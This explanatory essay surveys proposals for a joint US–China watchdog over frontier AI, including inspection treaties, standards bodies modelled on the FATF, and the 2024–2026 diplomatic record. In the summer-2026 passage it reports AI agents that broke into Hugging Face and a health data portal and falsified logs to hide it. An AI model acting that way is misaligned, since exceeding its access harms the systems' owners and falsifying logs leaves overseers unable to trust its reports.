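# Proposals for a joint US–China watchdog for advanced AI

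## What a joint watchdog would be, and what the two governments have agreed so far

A "joint watchdog" for advanced AI would be an organisation that the United States and China set up and run together, with or without other members, to oversee frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time). No such organisation exists. The proposals range from modest ones, for which "watchdog" is probably too strong a word, to ones close to an arms-control treaty. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to open a line for reporting AI accidents, neither of which is a joint body.

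The proposals differ in what the organisation would do and in who would belong to it.

### What it would do

Six functions recur in the proposals, listed here roughly from least to most intrusive: notifying, setting standards, testing, certifying, inspecting and enforcing.

Notification requires the least institutional setup. The two governments would create an incident channel to tell each other about serious AI accidents or misuse, and would agree on what counts as serious. The Center for American Progress called for such a channel, an "AI red phone", in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

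Setting standards means that the two countries agree in writing on what is dangerous, or what protection is good enough, and each applies the rule at home. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to start small here too, by defining a "genuine security threat" from a frontier model, as distinct from ordinary commercial rivalry. They would later use that definition to decide when pacing is due. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster, China Central Television, that many analysts took as a list of Beijing's conditions for talks.

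Testing goes a step further, because someone has to run the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The Chinese side has suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The Center for American Progress proposes a regular working group of officials, scientists and companies from both countries to find out what Beijing means by this.

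Certification is a formal finding that a model, company or country meets a stated standard. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify whole countries, and that member states refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. A country that regulated AI poorly would therefore lose trade.

Verification is any way of checking, without relying on trust, that a party does what it agreed to do. Inspection is verification by people or instruments admitted to a site. Most proposals for a joint watchdog borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked agency that uses a system of accounting and site visits, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*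 (2023) that the most powerful AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually.

Enforcement is the power to stop or punish violations. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, drafted a treaty that would cap the size of training runs and ban some AI research.

The order is only rough. A standards body might learn less about a country's laboratories than an incident channel does, since a country reveals a good deal by reporting an accident and nothing by writing a rule. An organisation can also have one of these powers without the next. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear sites but leaves governments and the UN Security Council to punish states that cheat.

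### Who would belong

The narrowest membership is the two countries alone. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue for starting there, with regular meetings of technical specialists from both governments, and are wary of anything more ambitious. Under their plan, neither side would negotiate or make concessions. Each would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, and act on its own judgment. Over time the meetings could widen into what the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, calls a trans-governmental network, in which regulators from many countries keep in constant touch but answer only to their own governments.

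A middle option is a larger group that the two countries lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty proposes this, with a US–China coalition at its centre that other states would join. Such a group differs from a bloc that only one of the two countries leads, such as the US-led coalition on AI rules that participants suggested at a G7 meeting in 2026.

The widest option is a body open to all states, which China's government says it prefers. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun asked for the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and Beijing has launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

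### Why these two countries

Developers train a frontier model by running huge numbers of arithmetic operations (FLOP) on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The processing power this takes is called compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so the number of operations is a crude measure of which models deserve attention. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Unlike ideas and software, chips are physical objects that someone could in principle count, and they sit in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

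According to The Economist in May 2026, the United States and China house about 90% of the world's frontier computing power. If that is right, a rule binding both countries would reach nearly every place where a company could train a frontier model today, while one that left out either would have a very large gap. This would support the judgment in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, that hopes for any global approach to safety rest on the two countries.

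The two countries are in different positions, however. American companies lead at the frontier, with the best chips and mostly closed models. The United States bars China from buying the most advanced of those chips, and Chinese companies have pursued wide adoption through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them. Even a watchdog that could monitor every large data centre would have little control over copies of a model already on other people's machines. American officials also accuse China of extracting capabilities from American systems, while China accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly. Both complaints tend to come up in talks about safety.

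### The official record

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talks focused on military uses. The United States sent technical experts led by a White House aide, Tarun Chhabra, and a State Department official, Seth Center. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation shifted to politics and trade.

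In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This narrow statement remains the most specific thing the two countries' leaders have said together about AI. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that it was not a formal agreement, and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to say it.

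A year later, on 30 October 2025, Xi met President Donald Trump in Busan, South Korea. Xi listed AI, along with money laundering and infectious disease, among the subjects on which the two countries might work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) found no clear American response. The first Chinese commitments listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) concern fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductor companies.

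The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit of May 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In answer to a question at a press briefing on 19 May, Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Both governments thus confirmed a dialogue, but Guo did not mention the purpose Bessent gave. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that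 its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public.

The subject became far more pressing over the summer. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. In one case, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built on OpenAI models entered Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Such development leads toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building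 more capable successors.

None of this produced much optimism before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". On the day of the talks, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position (The Korea Times, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*, 2026). Xi called for AI development that stays "always under human control".

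The summit nevertheless gave the two governments their first written commitments on AI under Trump and Xi. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. China's Foreign Ministry published its own one-page statement on 26 September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that this statement also includes a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The two texts match on the main points but give little detail. Neither government published a definition of an incident or a deadline for opening the channel, and neither promised to limit models, test them or open them to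 outsiders.

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because it says "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House reported that the two presidents had agreed to use the new term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, a much narrower subject for a dialogue than AI as a whole, but American documents now use the term to mean AI. Chinese officials have not adopted it, and days after the summit Guo referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

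Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed the emergency channel in September. It had been announced but was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), which cited Reuters, and senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Bessent said the two sides would use their next meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems.

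That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and lasted about an hour. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general.

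Trump gave a different account the next day in the White House briefing room, saying that Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would be, when they would come or how they would apply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had held that regulation would help China. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had rejected global regulation of AI the day before. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are a private arrangement between the two governments, as "the two of us" suggests.

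Bessent was more definite in a CNBC interview the same day, saying that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Taken at face value, this widens the 2024 declaration from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. But it rests on Bessent's word. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the military agreement nor the guardrails, and if the two presidents did settle either, the Chinese government chose not to tell its own public. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

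## The case for an agency with inspectors

So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of accidents. For people who want an inspectorate, this leaves out the main thing, because neither government could find out whether the other was telling the truth. Their argument, in its strongest form, has four steps:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, whichever country causes them.
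2. Neither the United States nor China can remove those risks alone.
3. A promise between rivals is worthless unless each can check that the other is keeping it.
4. So a standing body must do the checking.

### The argument and the replies to it

Engineered disease is the clearest example of a risk that crosses borders. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a contagious pathogen, the disease could spread to any country, regardless of where the model was built. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a post in the newsletter Sinocism drafted with an AI model, adds accidental nuclear escalation and destabilised financial markets. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that superintelligence could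 kill everyone, wherever it was built.

The main reply is that people disagree widely about how large these risks are. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. That is worrying, but most respondents gave a lower figure. Washington most readily discusses the risk of criminals getting hold of powerful models, and each country can do a good deal about that at home. Criminal hacking might justify a shared list of threats, but probably only a risk closer to extinction would justify foreign inspectors in a data centre.

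The claim that neither country can cope alone depends on how close their competitors are. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Critics can answer that a country may protect itself without stopping other developers, by repairing its software and preparing for epidemics. Scher and colleagues think that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons, and that attackers may have an advantage for a time even where defence eventually wins. This seems more convincing for pathogens than for software, because a developer that finds a software weakness early can also help to repair it early. But if, as they estimate, a joint pause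 would keep the two countries ahead for only a couple of years, an agreement between the two would not be enough either.

Unchecked promises can have some value. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons may be useful even though nobody verifies it, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed more commitments of this sort, including red lines around nuclear command systems and a military hotline, with no inspectorate, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A limit on training is harder to leave unchecked, since a company could get a better product by secretly training a larger model.

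Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, because everyone loses a race to superintelligence. They still want inspections, because China will assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States will assume the same of China. On this view, inspections serve more to ease fear than to deter cheating, and a country might need them even if its rival were entirely honest. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and European authors, make the more modest claim that verification could widen the range of things the two countries can agree on. They add that some of the available methods are more mature than others.

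The last step is the weakest, because two rivals can check each other without founding an agency. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the American–Soviet missile treaties left verification to the two parties. The agency they propose would itself rely mainly on national intelligence services, because they think giving an international body enough intelligence capability of its own would be unprecedented.

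There are still two good reasons for a standing body. First, dozens of countries could not all inspect one another without a central office. Second, the treaty's limit on training computation would need revising more often than diplomats could manage by reopening the treaty every few years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model trained at the limit could be as capable as one that would have taken 27 times as much computation when the parties signed.

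### A US-led body with China inside

OpenAI first called for an inspectorate in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems. Companies would voluntarily adopt parts of the regime first, and individual countries would follow. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. The three also suggested that the leading projects might agree to a yearly limit on the growth of capability, backed by the new organisation. They did not want to stop superintelligence, because they thought that would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail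 anyway.

OpenAI's 2026 idea is much vaguer. On 13 May, hours before Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a global body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane compared it to the IAEA. One way to set it up would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

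Despite the comparison, a network of testing institutes would lack an inspectorate's powers. It could evaluate the models that companies handed over, but somebody would have to give it the right to enter a data centre or stop a release, and Lehane's reported remarks mention neither power. The network would also lack a Chinese member. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that China has no specialised central body for AI safety and that several ministries and agencies share the work. They put the American centre's budget at only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

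It is also unclear whether Washington wants such a body. Claims Journal reported that White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, saw room for common cyber standards, since neither country wants "rogue actors" to misuse AI. But he expected the results to be "a little bit limited" because the two countries still have to protect themselves from each other, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*.

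Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more developed plan in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices US brokers under government oversight. AI companies would mostly fund it. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, and developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safety controls. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

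The rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger grew. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted most of the board members to be independent and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. His essay does not mention China, but it presents the American body as a starting point for shared international standards, which other countries would presumably adopt later.

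Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted outside testing and a single body under American leadership. They disagreed about how much power the government should have to block a release.

The advantages of this arrangement are that the United States could start without Chinese consent, no foreign government could block the body's work with a veto, and Chinese companies that wanted American customers would have a reason to submit their models. But the two countries would not run the body together. American institutions would write the standards, and China could accept them or stay out. Most of the leading companies are American, and China would have no independent way to find out if one of them broke the rules. By joining, Beijing would accept inspection by a rival that did not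 have to accept inspection in return. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Market access is only a partial answer, because it matters little to a developer of open-weight models.

### The most detailed plan for a jointly run body

Plans for a jointly run body tend to limit development rather than test finished models. The simplest limit is a cap on electricity. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's September visit, suggests that the two countries cap the gigawatts of new data centres each may build. They would declare their largest sites, account for their chips, and admit inspectors from a new organisation parallel to the IAEA. The post argues that every company would gain, because none can slow down alone without losing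 its position. It concedes that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

The United States and China would found the organisation and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could take part without signing. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

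The treaty's limits on a training run would depend on how many operations it uses. Runs below 10^22 operations would be unrestricted. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, including all the code and data, and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

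The draft's ceiling of 10^24 training operations is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it by mid-2025. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight models already released, so the draft would limit further training of old models to 10^23 operations.

To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would require monitoring of nearly all AI chips. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI services. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and members would normally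 refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

The most unusual provision is a ban on some research. If developers could keep improving their algorithms, they would eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to find. The treaty would therefore prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in organisations they considered high-risk. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limits last.

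Inspection would take two forms. The organisation would continuously monitor declared sites using people, cameras and measurements of power use. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved, the accused country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

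A member that suspected a breach would first ask the accused country for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets a member state sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, and the other members promise in advance not to retaliate if the action is proportionate. It seems very unlikely that either China or the United States would keep that promise after the other had bombed one of its data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and would still face attack if it then pursued superintelligence.

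Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six illustrative stages. The two presidents would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second stage would add secure lines between officials, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the governments would negotiate the limits and try out the monitoring, and in the fourth they would put the treaty into force. In the last two, researchers would solve the safety problems and the world would build superintelligence carefully. The incident channel that the governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, though they have skipped most of the first.

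### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead. The treaty would stop American companies from training larger models, and members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, which would reverse much of current American policy towards China. Secrets could leak through inspections. The treaty would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, and people would go without some of the benefits of better AI.

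They also accept that a government could abuse the systems the treaty creates, since centralised data centres and official lists of AI researchers would be useful to an authoritarian state. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. This is a good answer for someone who expects such a system soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting certain harm from surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

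Whether the whole bargain is worthwhile also depends on how likely human extinction is. If the chance is 10%, almost any of these burdens is worth accepting. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer a much lighter arrangement. Scher and colleagues recognise that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Running a body jointly

Even if both governments wanted an inspectorate, they would have trouble designing one to run together. Equal votes on a council of two give each member a veto, so the rules for handling disagreements matter most. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a medium-sized training run cannot start if either country's inspector refuses to sign. During a tariff dispute, for example, each side could hold up the other's research, including runs that nobody thinks are dangerous.

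Deadlock could also weaken the rules over time. The Director-General could tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both founders approved it. Either government could therefore restore the old limits by withholding approval. Fixed limits become less effective as algorithms improve, and the research ban would slow that improvement but probably couldn't stop it completely.

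Staffing would be just as awkward. The founders would have to agree on a Director-General every four years, and a Director-General who had embarrassed either of them could not expect a second term. Few people can recognise a disguised training run, as inspectors would need to. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Most of the best candidates would therefore come from the companies under inspection or their competitors.

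Chinese companies would also have to accept more scrutiny from foreigners than they now accept from Chinese evaluators. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express) that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory. American law does not require this either, though Amodei has proposed it.

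Under the draft, inspectors on a challenge inspection must pass on only what is relevant, and they could not carry data out of a training facility. But the technical body would have to give both the American and Chinese governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues want this because each government will trust only its own analysis. The body could therefore keep very little from either founder's intelligence services. A neutral secretariat that reported only whether a country had complied would protect secrets much better, but each government would have to trust an organisation in which its rival had half the power.

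The worst problem arises when the accused country sits on the council. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every council member, so China and the United States could each block inspections at home. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

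The draft does not require the council's consent for the use of force. A founder that could not get an inspector into a suspicious building could still decide for itself that the evidence was credible and attack it, and the council would review the decision afterwards. For a dispute between the founders, then, the treaty offers persuasion and military threats, but not the inspections that should come between them.

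Adding members to the council and excluding the accused country from the vote would close the gap, if the United States and China agreed to let others outvote them. A more realistic fix would be to turn the ceiling of 20 challenge inspections into a quota that each founder could use without the other's permission. Neither could then vote to block an inspection of a suspicious site, but each would have to let inspectors chosen by its rival into buildings it would rather keep closed.

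## The case for a standards body without inspectors, and the record of aviation and finance

A jointly run inspectorate would probably get stuck when the United States or China had to let the other's inspectors into a building. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would do without inspectors. In Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, he gave a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI little chance for now and argued for an international standards body that governments could set up within months (Trager, 2026). The body would judge whether each government regulates its AI companies properly, and leave oversight of the companies to the governments.

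### How Trager's body would work

The founders would create the body by a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. A treaty would take much longer, and in the United States it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Members would then agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. Trager suggests banning models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and requiring companies to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. Governments would also have to ensure that recursive self-improvement happens only under strict supervision and can be stopped.

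The body would certify countries that met the standards and publicly name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

The body could do much of its checking by reading public laws. For example, it could look up American statutes and executive orders to find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. Finding out whether the companies obey is harder. Trager would rely partly on agreements under which leading developers share information directly, and partly on the companies that rent out computing power. According to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, these providers would analyse activity on their servers and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. If every member imposed the same duty, no provider would have to worry about losing customers to a competitor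 that monitors them less. The reports could eventually feed a global register of computing power.

The comparison with banks fits Google poorly, because banks report money laundering by their customers, while Google trains its models in its own data centres and would have to report itself. The reporting duty would work better for developers that rent their computers.

The United States and China would hold permanent seats in the core group because they own most of the world's AI computing power. They would have to meet the same standards as everyone else, but the core group would decide by consensus, so either country could block a standard it disliked. An accused country could also block a finding against itself unless the rules excluded it from the decision, which is the same problem that weakens the inspectorate.

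### Why certify countries and not companies

The idea goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an "International AI Organization". In one version, a country would have to run three kinds of licensing to be certified. Developers would need a licence to train or release a model that used more than about 10^24 operations, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training. Companies that train with a lot of compute would also need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent its computers to an unlicensed developer.

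The main reason for certifying countries is to protect companies' secrets. Anyone who examines a leading company closely enough to judge its safety will probably learn some of its methods, and an international inspector might take them home. If the company's own government examines it, the secrets stay in the country. This should appeal to both Washington and Beijing, since each suspects the other of wanting to steal its technology.

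Trager and colleagues acknowledge that setting standards could still reveal secrets. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, the licensing threshold would be too high, but the United States would have to hint at the discovery to explain why. They suggest that a government could recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons, as intelligence services sometimes give the IAEA information without revealing their sources. Other governments would be less likely to act on such advice, particularly if it came from a rival.

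Certifying countries also partly answers the question of who would make Chinese developers comply. Under Trager's plan, the Chinese government would do so under Chinese law. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* identifies this question as the clearest gap in Demis Hassabis's plan for an American body.

### How pressure would reach a country that fails

If a country had several AI companies but no law requiring outside safety tests, the standards body would refuse to certify it. Other members could then stop buying AI products and services whose supply chains ran through that country, and stop selling its companies advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print the finest chips, Germany the optical equipment, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. The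 uncertified country's companies would lose customers and hardware, and would presumably ask their government to pass the law. Certified countries would get easier access to models, computing power and trade deals.

Trade restrictions like these often fail because they also hurt the country imposing them. Each member would rather keep trading with the offender while the others stop. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested certifying a country only if it writes the restrictions into its own law. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, and governments would need to make a political effort to avoid punishing the offender. The researchers say this has worked in parts of shipping regulation, but warn that if a large market left, others might follow until this stronger arrangement collapsed.

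Software is the weak point, because a model is a file, which customs officers cannot stop as easily as a chip-making machine. Trager and colleagues concede that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. If a factory in a certified country designs a pump with the help of an open-weight model from an uncertified country, customs forms would not show that the model was used.

### What the Financial Action Task Force has achieved

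Trager's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, including every major financial centre, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. The United States and China are both members (FATF, 2026), so they already belong to an organisation that assesses them. Russia's membership has been suspended since February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, which shows that such a body cannot be kept free of politics.

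Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Governments built nuclear weapons at sites that others could identify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure spread around the world. Banks likewise compete across borders while sharing a risk that none of them can contain alone. This description fits how people use AI, but it fits training less well because developers train frontier models in a limited number of very large data centres, which others can also identify.

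Officials from FATF's member countries review one another's governments, but FATF does not inspect banks. The reviewers give two sets of grades, according to *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) from the legal guide Legal 500. Technical compliance measures whether a country has the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations require. Effectiveness measures how well they work, rated against 11 goals on a four-level scale from high to low.

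Assessors cannot determine the second set of grades by reading statutes. For the latest evaluation of the United States, they visited the country for nearly three weeks in March 2026. A body that copied FATF would therefore need people who travel to other countries and question regulators, and it would be "without inspectors" only in the sense that none entered laboratories or data centres.

FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The black list is for the worst cases, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to all blacklisted countries and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures, according to *International cooperation* by the Finnish regulator Finanssivalvonta.

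Neither list binds a bank directly. In the United States the obligations come from domestic law, and grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected with a country, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains. But a bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined heavily and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. The Canadian bank TD paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties after it processed more than $400 million for a money-laundering network without reporting it in time, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). The risk of such a fine may lead a bank to turn away customers in listed countries. Trager says that banks often leave blacklisted countries, while grey-listed ones face higher costs and less investment.

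Côte d'Ivoire is a recent example. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit payments. The government agreed to an action plan, supervised its banks more closely, made company ownership easier to trace and prosecuted more cases. In June 2026 FATF found that it had substantially completed the plan and sent a team to check. It left the list on 30 October 2026. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* cautions that removal does not guarantee cheaper borrowing. The reforms might have happened anyway, but their timing and the content of the plan suggest that the listing contributed substantially to them.

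FATF's overall record is less impressive. By its own measure, 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% a decade earlier, but only 21% were effective in practice, the trade site CoinGeek reported. In the least developed countries, assessors rated 84% of outcomes as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

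The objection that governments will adopt standards on paper and then neglect them is largely right about finance. FATF deserves some credit for measuring this failure, which it would have missed if it had only counted laws. How much the gap matters for AI depends on the danger. A body that improves practice in a minority of countries is still useful if the aim is to make ordinary misuse rarer, but 21% is a poor result if one badly supervised model could cause a catastrophe.

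### Leverage over the two largest suppliers

Côte d'Ivoire was much more dependent on foreign banks than they were on it. Standards for frontier AI would have to work on the United States and China, and FATF's dealings with the United States are an unusually direct test of what happens when a very powerful member fails to meet its standards.

In 2016 FATF found that American authorities could not get accurate information in time about who really owned a company (*United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*). Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to the US Treasury on 1 January 2024. That March FATF raised the relevant grade two steps, from non-compliant to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*). Up to that point the US case was much like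 Côte d'Ivoire's, though slower.

The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The original rule would have covered 32 million companies, while the new one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). The Treasury also plans to delete the information it has already collected about Americans.

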